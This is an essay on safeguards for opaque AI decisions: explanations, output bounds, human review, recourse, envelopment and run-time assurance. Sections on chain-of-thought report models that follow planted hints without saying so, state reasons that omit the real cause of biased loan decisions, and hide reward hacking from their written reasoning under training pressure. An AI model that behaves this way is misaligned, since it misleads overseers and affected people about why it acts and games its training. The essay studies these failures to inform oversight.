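# Output bounds, human review and recourse as safeguards for AI decisions without explanation

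## Why AI decisions are used without explanations

Output bounds, human review and recourse are safeguards for decisions that an AI system makes or shapes when nobody can reliably state the system's reasons. Such decisions are now common. Lenders use AI systems to screen applications, employers use them to choose candidates for interview, and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk. These systems often return only a score or a yes-or-no answer, with no supporting information that a person could check.

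A system is *opaque* if people can observe its inputs and outputs but nobody can reliably state why it gave a particular output. An *explanation* is an account of why a system gave a particular output in a particular case. Evidence that the outputs are usually right is not an explanation. A lender may know that nearly all the applicants its model approves repay their loans, yet not know why the model turned down a particular shopkeeper. The *decision subject* is the person or organisation that the decision is about, in this case the shopkeeper.

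In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) proposed that a useful explanation lets an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the output. It should therefore answer at least one of these questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions?

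### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and many later works, including *Data over dialogue* (2025), start from them. The first is secrecy, where a company does not disclose its training data or model. The second is lack of expertise, where the information is available but the reader cannot follow code or statistics. The third is complexity that even the developers cannot understand, which Burrell traced to a mismatch between optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

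Complexity has this effect because developers train a neural network instead of writing its rules. Training adjusts a vast number of weights, the numerical settings that turn an input into an output, until the outputs fit the training examples. Anyone with access can print out every weight, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people who could understand such a machine in principle cannot survey that many connections in practice.

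Burrell separated the sources because they call for different remedies, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes up for regulators. A court can order a company to disclose, and an expert can read code on a layperson's behalf, but neither helps much if the developers themselves do not know the reason for a decision. The decision subject can seldom tell which case applies. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, gives the example of a bank that rejects a credit card application without justification. The rejection letter would read the same whether the bank could find out the reason but prefers not to give it, or its own analysts do not know it.

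### Cost and accuracy

Sometimes AI decisions go unexplained because explanations cost too much. Google's 2019 white paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* conceded that people with enough time and expertise can usually get some indication of how a complex system functions, but held that doing so will "seldom be economically viable at scale". Google sells such systems and has an interest in light requirements, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues make the same point about doctors. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so the profession asks this of new graduates and not of experienced staff. With AI, the expense comes earlier, because a system holds no record of a decision unless its designers planned for one, whereas a doctor can usually give reasons later if a patient sues.

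Requiring explanations can also reduce accuracy. Developers may reject a model because its solution cannot be broken down into factors a person can follow, or staff may replace its answer with a worse one that is easier to defend. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that if the unexplained version makes fewer errors overall, society might prefer to monitor it and check that the errors do not fall on protected groups.

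They still thought that developers could, in most cases, supply the kind of explanation that the law requires of people, without examining the model's internal workings. For example, a developer can submit the same loan application again with only the applicant's race changed and compare the results. This works only if someone knows in advance which factor to vary and can vary it alone. To test whether a face-scanning security system discriminates by gender, an investigator would need a second face that matched the first in everything except gender.

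### Stated reasons that do not match the cause

Language models appear to offer an easier way to explain decisions, because many of them write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. If that text described what drove the answer, every decision would come with an explanation. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* when it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output.

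In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) gather evidence that it often fails this standard. In one case, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, internally computed 36 + 59. The model combined a stored rough answer, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, with ordinary arithmetic. When asked how it had reached the result, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits and did not mention the stored answer.

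Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking a question twice, the second time with a suggested answer in the prompt. If the model switches to that answer, the hint must have influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues relay a caution that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful reasoning is.

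Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 hard science questions that it had shown it could answer. All eleven chose a wrong option more often when a simple planted hint pointed to it than when there was no hint. The rate at which they followed the hint without mentioning it ranged from 3 percentage points above that baseline for two open models to 38 points above it for GPT-5.5.

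The researchers then made the hint harder by replacing the named answer with a rule for computing one, such as adding two letters' positions in the alphabet and taking the remainder after division by four. For most models, the rate of following the hint without disclosing it fell to about the baseline. Opus 4.8 still followed these hints, but its reasoning nearly always disclosed that it had. The likely explanation is that a model that cannot compute the answer internally has to write out the steps, where a monitor can read them. However, the experiment cannot rule out that models are simply less inclined to act on a hint once they have to reason about it.

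This is encouraging for anyone watching for elaborate misconduct, but much less so for a loan applicant, because a model can favor or disfavor a kind of person without reasoning through any steps. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as hiring screeners, loan officers and university admissions officers. They made two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and counted the pairs where the decision flipped. Since some decisions flip by chance, they tested whether flips in one direction significantly outnumbered flips in the other. Another model then checked whether the reasoning in the flipped pairs cited the attribute as a reason for the decision.

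In a test of Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,500 loan applications, adding one sentence about religious affiliation shifted the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. The model's stated reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. These effects are small, and about a third of all the effects flagged in the study have confidence intervals that include zero. Still, an applicant who trusted the stated reason would try to lower a debt ratio that the model had accepted in the other version of the application.

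Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as an explanation. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The analysis examined a training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning, and looked for reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without properly doing the task. Hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions stayed roughly constant, which Google took as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning had caused the drop. This was one small run and was not part of any production model. But a lender that trained its model to produce acceptable-sounding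 grounds for refusal would be applying much the same pressure.

Training also seems able to push in the other direction. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method that makes models acknowledge planted hints more openly. In its examples, the model may work out the right answer, note that the supplied information points elsewhere, and then give the wrong answer anyway. The person affected would get a more accurate account of the decision, but the decision would still be bad.

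Many researchers still rely on a model's stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, and found that 21.7% had a central method or safety claim that depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

### What people want explanations for

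The most practical use of an explanation is finding errors. It can show that a lender never looked at the applicant's credit report, or relied on something irrelevant. It also gives the person affected grounds to challenge the decision, which matters more when they have few alternatives. Google contrasts a restaurant that allocates tables by algorithm, where an unhappy diner can ask for another table or leave, with a parole hearing, where the prisoner has no such options.

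Explanations also help to assign responsibility for a harmful decision, which depends partly on whether the decision came from false information, faulty reasoning or intent. Developers want explanations so that they can improve the system, and unfaithful explanations are especially harmful for this purpose. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who relied on that reasoning would repair the wrong part of the system.

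Respect is harder to define. Müller argues that when someone asks why a bank refused them, they want reasons that justify the refusal, not only an account of what caused it. A complete printout of the model's weights would supply the causes but would not justify the decision. An institution that gives reasons treats the person as someone it owes an answer, even if the answer changes nothing.

People do not reliably meet these standards either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that humans are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, and that American law does not require a jury to explain why it believed a witness. One justification for that exemption is that public accountability might push jurors towards popular but legally wrong verdicts.

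### Early proposals for substitutes

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two other tools. *Empirical evidence* measures a system's overall performance. It might show that an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, or that a loan model approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in this aggregate evidence, but it cannot determine blame for any one decision. *Theoretical guarantees* are proofs that a system follows a stated procedure. People trust encryption on this basis and could trust a vote count or a lottery too, but the method works only if someone can specify the problem completely. The paper argues that explanation is most useful where the objectives are unclear and the inputs may be wrong. Hiring and parole fit that description fairly well, so the two alternatives are weakest in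 many of the cases that people care about most.

Google's white paper addressed cases where no adequate explanation is feasible, for technical or commercial reasons, and recommended a combination of four methods:

- flagging, by which users report outputs that look wrong;
- contesting, by which they appeal against an outcome;
- adversarial testing, in which a team tries to make the system fail;
- auditing, in which internal or outside examiners review the documents or feed in a range of inputs and check the results.

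Google considered the ability to contest decisions especially important for unexplained systems, and thought a phone call with a person who can review the case more robust than an address for complaints. It added that manual review will not always be possible at the likely volume of requests. Elsewhere in the paper, Google values explanations because they supply grounds for an appeal. Its list of safeguards therefore leaves a problem unresolved, since people who get no explanation have the greatest need to contest decisions but the least to base an appeal on.

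None of the four methods stops a bad output before it does harm, unless a tester happened to find it first. The white paper comes closer to such a method in its discussion of safety, which gives the example of a robot barista that must deliver coffee in the shortest possible time and might throw the cup if nothing limited its actions.

### Three safeguards, by when they act

Scholars dispute whether anything can fully replace an explanation. The following safeguards at least do not need one in order to operate.

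An *output bound* is a rule that determines which of a model's outputs may take effect. Something outside the model enforces the rule before any output takes effect. The bound can be a range, a rate limit, a total cap or a list of permitted actions. For example, an infusion pump with a maximum dose will not deliver a larger one, whatever caused the model to output it. The philosopher Scott Robbins would also restrict an opaque system's task, data and setting.

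In *human review*, a person with the power to change the output examines it before it takes effect or soon after. Reviewers who cannot learn the system's reasons can still read the file, form their own view of the case and compare it with the output.

*Recourse* is any means by which a decision subject can afterwards get the decision changed or the harm repaired, from a fresh decision to compensation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat an explanation as worthwhile only if someone can act on it, so explanation depends on recourse more than the reverse. The law has long provided some recourse without requiring reasons. Under American product liability law, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages, and the court doesn't have to determine how the manufacturer chose the design.

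## Restricting the task, the inputs and the setting

An output bound restricts only what a system may do. Operators can also restrict what they use it for, which data they train it on, what inputs it receives and where it runs. Together, these restrictions are called the system's *envelope*, and building one is called *envelopment*.

The term comes from robotics, where an envelope is the space a robot can reach. Factories mark this space with stripes on the floor and keep people out of it. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) explains the practice with a principle from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: a robot must be able to handle more situations than its surroundings can present. Engineers can meet that requirement by making the robot more capable or its surroundings simpler. For example, a robot arm that cannot recognise people is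 safe enough if nobody ever comes within its reach.

In *Enveloping the World*, the philosopher Floridi (2013) applied the idea outside the factory. His example is the dishwasher, a robot whose envelope is a closed box suited to the few things it can do. Washing dishes at a sink would be much harder for a humanoid robot. It might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate, and its owner might also expect it to sweep up broken glass.

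Those mishaps come from *AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019), which applied the idea of envelopment to ethics. Floridi had described the conditions under which machines succeed. Robbins argued that the same conditions make an opaque system acceptable, and that using the system is unethical if nobody can build the envelope.

### Five things to know about a system

Robbins holds that people must know five things about a system before they can envelop it: its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries. These are easy to state for a program that checks moles for cancer. Its developers trained it on pictures of moles. Its input is a picture of a mole, its function is to classify that mole, and its output is either "malignant" or "not malignant". A clinic can make sure that the program receives only pictures of moles.

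People can use the training data to identify where a system is likely to fail. Skin-cancer programs trained mostly on fair-skinned patients do poorly on darker skin, and a clinic that knows this can test the program on darker-skinned patients first or restrict its use. Sometimes a system should not be used at all. Robbins thinks that police forces should not use crime-prediction systems trained on data biased against African Americans, and that developers should fix the data if they can.

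Boundaries are the situations a system can encounter, and inputs are the combined data its sensors collect in them. A robot vacuum cleaner's boundary is one floor of a home, which the owner can walk round to look for hazards. A robot that guided blind people outdoors would have no such boundary, so nobody could survey its possible inputs in advance.

A system's function is its purpose, and its outputs are everything it can do. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, and its outputs include every turn, swerve and use of the brakes. Knowing only the function is not enough, because a system might achieve it in a way nobody wanted. Robbins imagines a program for the board game Go whose function is to stop the opponent from winning, and which messes up the board when it is about to lose.

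### The argument

Robbins's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some opaque systems are valuable because they do not work by reasons that people can put into words. A mole classifier that outperforms dermatologists might lose its advantage if it had to reason as they do.
2. Opacity is dangerous when it leaves people unable to foresee what harm a system could do.
3. People who know the training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries can foresee the possible harms without knowing how the system reaches its outputs.
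4. They can then restrict the system so that the unacceptable harms cannot occur, accept the risk that remains, or decline to use it.
5. An opaque system is therefore acceptable inside a suitable envelope. It is unacceptable if people know too little to build one, or if building one would be too difficult or expensive.

Digital assistants are his example of knowing too little. In 2018 an Amazon Echo recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said that the device had mistaken parts of the conversation for a series of requests. This explanation was of little help to other owners who wanted to prevent a repeat, because they did not know which sounds would trigger which of the device's many functions.

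Robbins's argument depends mainly on the claim that knowing five external facts about a system is enough to foresee its harms. Robbins's own cases test this claim.

### Go, emergency calls, triage and cars

AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is the easiest case. Every output is a legal move, so no position on the board can lead it to do harm. Robbins remarks that this would still be true if its input were live security-camera footage from all over the world. His general rule is that if nobody can foresee a system's inputs, its outputs must be limited so that unexpected inputs do no harm. Go moves are harmless because nothing outside the game depends on them, not because the list of possible moves is short. A trading program that could only buy or sell would have an even shorter list of outputs, and it could still ruin its owner.

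More depends on his next example, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler when it detects voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. It has two possible outputs, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Someone is in cardiac arrest | Nobody is in cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The alert may help to save a life | An ambulance may go out unnecessarily |
| No alert | The call goes on as it would have without the program | The call goes on as it would have without the program |

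The worst outcome is a missed cardiac arrest, and Robbins argues that this has the same consequences as it would on a call without the program. If he is right, the program can only add to the number of arrests that handlers recognise, though it will also cause some wasted journeys. Anyone can weigh the extra arrests recognised against the wasted journeys without knowing how the program analyses voices.

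The argument assumes that handlers keep listening as carefully as they did before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handler working alone recognises 75 of every 100 cardiac arrests, that the program detects 85, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she listens as carefully as before, she catches about 11 of the 15 that the program misses, and together they find about 96. If she assumes nothing is wrong whenever the program gives no alert, they find only 85. That is still more than 75, so a hospital looking only at the totals would see an improvement. Yet the handler working alone would have recognised about 11 of the 15 arrests that are now missed.

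Robbins offers no evidence on whether handlers do come to rely on the program in this way, which would have to be tested by experiment. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the general tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The section on how well reviewers catch errors covers the research. The possibility alone is a problem for Robbins's argument, because the harm from the program's misses could grow while all five facts about the program stayed the same. An adequate envelope would also have to cover what people do with the output, for example by requiring handlers to ask their usual questions whether or not an alert appears.

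Robbins contrasts the detector with an imaginary hospital robot that sees and talks to arriving patients and decides their place in the queue. He rejects the robot because it could receive too many different inputs for anyone to predict how it might harm people. He also thinks it nearly impossible to establish whether the robot does less harm than human staff, especially before it is in use.

These reasons do not separate the two machines very well. Live sound from a telephone line, with its panic, accents and background noise, is also an open-ended input. And a hospital could have the robot rank patients without acting on the rankings, then compare them with the nurses' decisions and the patients' outcomes. The more important difference is that a trained person is still on the line when the detector misses a cardiac arrest, while the robot's ranking decides who waits and Robbins describes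 nobody who would check it.

Driverless cars receive unpredictable inputs, and their outputs can be fatal. A full envelope would need roads that transmit signals to the cars, so that mud on a stop sign or heavy fog would not matter. It would also have to exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and keep the cars inside. Because such an envelope is so hard to build, Robbins concludes that putting the cars on ordinary roads is unethical.

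Robbins acknowledges Elon Musk's objection that people who oppose autonomous cars are "killing people", because the cars will save lives in the long run. He replies that other kinds of AI would still have plenty of room to thrive, which addresses a worry about innovation but not Musk's objection. If the cars did kill fewer people than human drivers, the lives lost by keeping them off the road would need to count against that restriction. Robbins seems to think that dying because of a machine's unknown reasons is a distinct wrong that no number of lives saved can offset. A reader who disagrees will want crash statistics as well as an envelope.

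### The Danish Business Authority

The most detailed account of envelopment in practice comes from the Danish Business Authority, which has about 700 staff, keeps Denmark's company register and receives about 292,000 annual statements a year. Asatiani and colleagues studied eight of its AI projects between 2018 and 2020 and interviewed everyone in its Machine Learning Lab. While analysing the interviews, the researchers recognised that the agency's methods resembled envelopment, although the agency had not taken them from Floridi or Robbins. Their evidence consists of interviews, documents and the observations of a co-author whose doctorate the agency half funded. It shows how staff built and used the restrictions, but not how many errors the restrictions prevented.

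One project used a neural network to check whether the founding documents of new companies were signed. The network received an image and returned the probabilities that the document had a physical signature, a digital one or none. When a tester gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the toy as a signed document.

The network had learned only from scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its answer to anything else was unpredictable. According to Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems*, the lab had about 6,000 labelled documents and held some back from training to test the network. This test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it included only documents. The tester, who worked for an outside vendor, found it by trying something other than a document.

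The agency responded by adding a filter that rejects any image other than a photograph of a paper document, and staff changed the workflow so that every submission passes through it before the signature check. Nobody had to find out why the toy had looked signed. The filter keeps out toys, but a photograph of some other signed piece of paper would presumably get through.

The reports that companies file are also subject to around 160 rules, according to a consultant at the agency. Some check technical matters, such as whether a report uses the right data format, and others check the content, such as whether assets and liabilities match. Some rules block a filing until the company corrects the error, while others only warn the filer of a possible mistake and let them continue. Because people wrote these rules, staff can explain each of them, even where the model that later reads the report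 is opaque.

The agency also refuses to use models that keep learning from new data while in operation. With such a model, the same document could get one result in March and another in June, and nobody would have approved the change. Staff instead train a model, freeze it, and accept that it "will not become smart until we retrain it", as a team leader put it. A frozen model can therefore miss new patterns of fraud. Case workers recalled a wave of fraud among bakeries, but a model that kept looking for bakeries would miss the same kind of fraud in firms that now sold flowers or computers. *The Danish Business Authority’s Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes the methods the agency has since had to develop for checking its systems continually after launch.

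Case workers can raise or lower the threshold that the lab suggests for some models, and they can "mute" a model altogether. They muted one model after finding its output useless, and the lab took it down for retraining. The lab prefers many small models with narrow tasks to one large system, so the rest of the work continues when one model is muted.

### When a person can supply the reason

A company whose founding document fails the signature check may call to ask why. According to a data scientist, the case worker says that the document is unsigned, and if the caller asks how she knows, she replies, "I have looked at the document. It is not signed." She does not have to explain what the neural network computed.

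Her answer gives a true reason that justifies the agency's refusal, and the company can act on it by signing. It doesn't explain the network's output, because the network may have rejected the document over a smudge. As Müller argued about bank refusals, people who ask why often want this kind of justification.

She can do this only because the output is easy to verify. She can quickly see the correct answer on the page without the network's help. Fraud is harder to verify, because no single line on a registration form shows that the founders intend to cheat on their taxes. IRCAI's *Danish Business Authority (DBA) Fraud Detection*, an entry in a catalogue of public-sector AI, describes a fraud model at the agency that analyses interactions among 224 parameters. A case worker could not tell whether the model was right just by looking at the same file.

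The agency treated the two tasks differently for this reason. It accepted an opaque network for signatures but rejected a deep neural network for detecting fraud among new companies as too complex to explain. It instead chose gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, because its data scientists said this method could at least show which factors mattered most. One of them said that the harder it is for the case worker to see the right answer, the more important it is "for the algorithm to be able to explain itself". The choice was a compromise, since Asatiani and colleagues note that boosting makes a decision tree far more difficult to explain.

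A loan decision is harder still to verify, because nobody can know on the day whether the applicant will repay, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody will ever find out. A loan officer can form her own opinion and give reasons for it, but she cannot check the model's answer as the Danish case worker can. The method therefore works best where the machine mainly saves time on a job that people can already do reliably, and it helps much less where the machine's main attraction is that it might detect something people cannot.

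Even the signature check protects some people better than others. According to the 2020 article, case workers review documents that the network classifies as incomplete or classifies with low confidence. This protects honest founders by catching wrongful refusals. But a document that the network wrongly accepts with high confidence may go through unreviewed, although according to the 2021 article a case worker always verifies a model's suggestion. The toy was wrongly accepted, so if the network's confidence was high, this kind of check would have missed it and only the filter would have stopped it.

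Asatiani and colleagues caution that an organisation should make a serious effort to find an interpretable model before it envelops an opaque one. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a problem with limited data usually has many almost equally accurate solutions, and that there is a good chance at least one is simple enough to understand. The agency's experience fits this argument, since choosing a more transparent model reduced performance only negligibly in most of its projects.

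### Objections

A system can be enveloped even if nobody should carry out its task, or if it does the task badly. Robbins concedes both points. People could know all five facts about a machine that designs a deadly virus, and an enveloped system may be "spectacularly bad" at its job. He replies that envelopment makes these faults easier to find. When developers have to state a system's function, people can debate whether that function is acceptable, and testers can measure the system against it. At the Danish agency, this debate hardly came up because the law already defined each project's purpose. A private company would have fewer such limits.

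Lending shows how much this concession matters. A credit model is easy to envelop because it takes in an application form and returns a yes or a no, and the bank uses it for nothing else. Yet Robbins says that an opaque system should not decide on loans, because a refused applicant deserves an explanation. That verdict does not follow from his five conditions. It has to come from a separate judgement about which decisions require reasons, and enveloping the system does not supply those reasons.

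Floridi raised another objection, asking whether technologies will "constrain our physical and conceptual spaces" and make people adjust to them. Roads rebuilt for driverless cars might leave people who cannot afford one with crumbling streets. Robbins shares the concern and answers that people should work out what envelope a machine needs before they adopt it, so that they can still reject it if the envelope demands too much. Sometimes the operator can adapt instead of the public. When Danish citizens sent in photographs of their identity documents taken at odd angles, the agency's text-reading software returned very bad results. The lab responded by adding a step that rotated the images, rather than by demanding better photographs.

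The objection from general-purpose systems has grown the most since 2019. Robbins recognised that his requirements would exclude a machine that performs many different tasks, produces a variety of outputs and accepts unlimited inputs. He did not see this as a problem, since general AI was "not even on the horizon", and he compared debating its ethics to debating the ethics of eating unicorn meat. Floridi likewise wrote in the Financial Times that existing smart technologies were no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon.

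General-purpose language models are now widely used, and they have the features that Robbins said no envelope could accommodate. If his argument is sound, a large share of everyday AI use is unacceptable, whereas in 2019 the argument seemed to rule out only a few gadgets and cars.

One way to defend the argument is to envelop each use of a model instead of the model itself. A lender could build a tool that passes a language model one application at a time and accepts only "approve", "decline" or "refer to a person" in return. Robbins provides some support for this when he argues that people should judge a car containing many algorithms as a whole, by the outputs its users experience, as well as checking each part. By that standard, the lender's tool has a clear function, a short list of outputs and a definite setting.

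Restricting a language model to loan decisions would not solve the problem of its training data. The lender did not choose the enormous body of text the model learned from and usually cannot inspect it, so the lender cannot predict which applicants the model will treat badly. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models as loan officers, a task about as narrow, and some of the models' decisions still changed with the applicant's religion.

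A general-purpose assistant is harder to defend by restricting its task, because narrowing it would remove the reason for having it. It also fails the rule that Robbins drew from Go, since its inputs are unpredictable and its outputs can include dangerous medical advice. Defending such an assistant requires other grounds, such as measured error rates or strict limits on what it can do without approval.

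## Bounds on numbers and physical actions

Limits are easiest to write when a system's output is a number, such as a dose, a price or a steering angle. A few lines of ordinary code can check the number against a limit before it takes effect, and engineers can test that code by feeding it bad values.

### Range, rate and total

In the formulas below, *a* is the number the model outputs and *u* is the number that takes effect. A *range limit* keeps *u* between a lowest value L and a highest value U:

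u = min(max(a, L), U)

Suppose software may set a room's temperature only between 16 and 24 °C. An output of 21 passes unchanged, 90 becomes 24, and −5 becomes 16. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this hard clamping. They also describe smooth clamping, which uses a curve that levels off towards the limit, but a smooth curve can also change acceptable outputs. With a range of −1 to 1 and the curve tanh(a), an output of 0.8 becomes about 0.66.

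A *rate limit* restricts how far the value can move from one step to the next:

|u(t) − u(t−1)| ≤ r

If the room's setting can change by only one degree every ten minutes, it takes 80 minutes to go from 16 to 24 whatever the model outputs, which leaves time for someone to notice. The same delay would be dangerous in a car that has to brake suddenly. "Rate limit" can also mean a maximum number of actions in a given period, such as 500 payments an hour.

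A *total cap* adds up everything that has taken effect during a period and blocks any action that would push the sum above a ceiling C:

u(1) + u(2) + … + u(t) ≤ C

To enforce a total cap, the software has to count past actions accurately and stop when the count reaches the cap, and either step can fail.

### A refund system

Imagine an online shop whose AI system grants refunds of up to £200 each, and no more than 500 an hour. Each refund looks modest. But a fault, or a trick that customers share online, could make the system pay the maximum every time, and the shop would lose £100,000 an hour. A total cap of £5,000 an hour changes the worst case:

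| Bounds in force | Most the shop can pay out in an hour | Most it can pay out in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| £200 per refund | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| £200 per refund, 500 refunds an hour | £100,000 | £800,000 |
| The same, plus £5,000 in total an hour | £5,000 | £40,000 |

How the software counts an hour also matters. If the count resets at two o'clock, the system could pay out £5,000 in the three minutes before two and another £5,000 in the three minutes after. Always counting payments over the previous 60 minutes prevents this.

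The shop can set the £5,000 cap without knowing how the model reaches its decisions, but it needs to know its ordinary demand for refunds and how much it can afford to lose. If genuine refunds usually come to £2,000 an hour, the cap leaves plenty of room. After a product recall they might reach £20,000 an hour, and the cap would then delay refunds to honest customers until someone raised it.

The cap limits one kind of loss but does not make any individual decision correct. The system could refund £40 to someone who never bought anything, and the payment would satisfy all three bounds. Such an *in-range error* gets through unless a person catches it.

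The cap also does not protect customers whom the system wrongly refuses. A model that refused everyone would pay nothing, so it would never reach the cap. Protecting these customers takes a separate bound on refusals. Google's white paper suggests that an operator could prevent the system from refusing a low-value return from a customer in good standing who has shopped there for at least five years. Such a rule protects only the customers whom the operator thought to include.

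### Bounds that depend on the situation

A fixed limit does not change with circumstances. A speed of 50 km/h may be safe on an empty road but fatal a few metres from a wall. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash. Engineers therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set in which the system can still avoid breaking one later.

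A *state-dependent bound* admits an action only if a trusted backup controller could still recover afterwards. For a car approaching a wall, the backup is full braking. A car with speed v and braking power b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so it can recover only if the distance d to the wall is at least that long:

v²/2b ≤ d

Suppose the car is 25 metres from the wall, travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The model outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared for one second. Afterwards the car would be 13.5 metres from the wall, travelling at 13 metres per second, and would need 10.6 metres to stop, so the bound allows the action. A second later, the model outputs the same acceleration. This time the car would reach the wall before the second was over, so the bound blocks the action and the backup applies the brakes. The car stops almost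 three metres from the wall.

Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) sets out the procedure. At each step, the main controller outputs an action, and a monitor uses a mathematical model of the machine to predict the next state. If that state is safe, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the backup's action takes effect. In symbols:

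u = a, if the predicted next state is recoverable
u = the backup's action, otherwise

After any action that passes the check, the backup can still bring the machine to safety if the next output is bad. The machine stays safe while the procedure runs, provided it started in a recoverable state and the predictions are right. A monitor cannot simulate the backup forever, so it checks whether the backup reaches a state that engineers already know is safe. Hobbs and colleagues mention a car at rest, an aeroplane flying in circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit.

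*Run-time assurance* is the general name for filters that check a controller's outputs while it operates. When the controller is still learning by trial and error, researchers often call the filter a *shield*.

The main controller can be a human. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fighter dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him three times over the radio to recover. At about the third shout, an automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system used no information about why the aircraft was diving, so it would have done the same if the pilot had been awake and confused, or if a neural network had been flying.

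This independence is the main attraction of run-time assurance for anyone using an opaque controller. Engineers have to verify the simpler monitor and backup, but they need not repeat that work when they update the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that run-time assurance should supplement people's confidence in the main controller rather than replace it.

The guarantee also fails if the model of the machine is wrong. On ice, the car in the example might brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It would then need 42 metres to stop from 13 metres per second, and the monitor would have allowed an action that led to a crash. Engineers could assume icy roads all year round, but such a cautious bound would block many safe actions. Under that assumption, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would need the full 25 metres to stop, so the bound would never have let it accelerate.

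Even a filter that correctly prevents collisions may leave a vehicle unable to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work concentrated on collisions, road boundaries and individual manoeuvres. The paper instead evaluates whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget after a command.

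The method suits machines because engineers can use physics to predict fairly well what braking will do. A lender has no comparable model of how refusing a loan will affect a family, and no backup that reliably restores the family's previous situation.

### Clamping, rejecting and falling back

How software responds when an output breaks a bound can matter as much as the bound itself. The software can *clamp* the output to the nearest permitted value, *reject* it and do nothing, or use a *fallback* such as a default value, a simpler controller or a referral to a person.

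Suppose the refund system outputs £9,000 for an item that cost £90. If the output is clamped to the £200 limit, the customer still receives the wrong amount. If it is rejected, the customer receives nothing and has to ask again. A referral takes some staff time, but an employee can look up the price and pay £90. Clamping works well for a thermostat, where 24 degrees is nearly as good as 24.5, but badly when an output far outside the range is a sign that the whole calculation has gone wrong.

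Clamping also requires a nearest permitted value, which a choice between medical treatments may not have because the treatments do not lie along a scale. Rejecting an output is a problem for machines in motion, because an aircraft keeps flying while the software does nothing. A fallback avoids both problems if engineers have prepared a suitable one, though fallbacks can also cause harm.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three such methods on controllers that learn by trial and error. One method replaced an unsafe action with a safe one, such as a backup controller's action. Another moved the unsafe action to the closest safe one, which is a form of clamping. The third, called masking, let the controller choose only from safe actions. The researchers tested the methods with five learning algorithms on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and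 stabilising a small drone in two dimensions.

All three methods kept the controllers safe, and replacement gave the best performance on average. This is evidence against assuming that the smallest correction is always best. But results from two standard control problems don't show which method would work best in a hospital or a bank, and the researchers limited their conclusion to the applications they tested.

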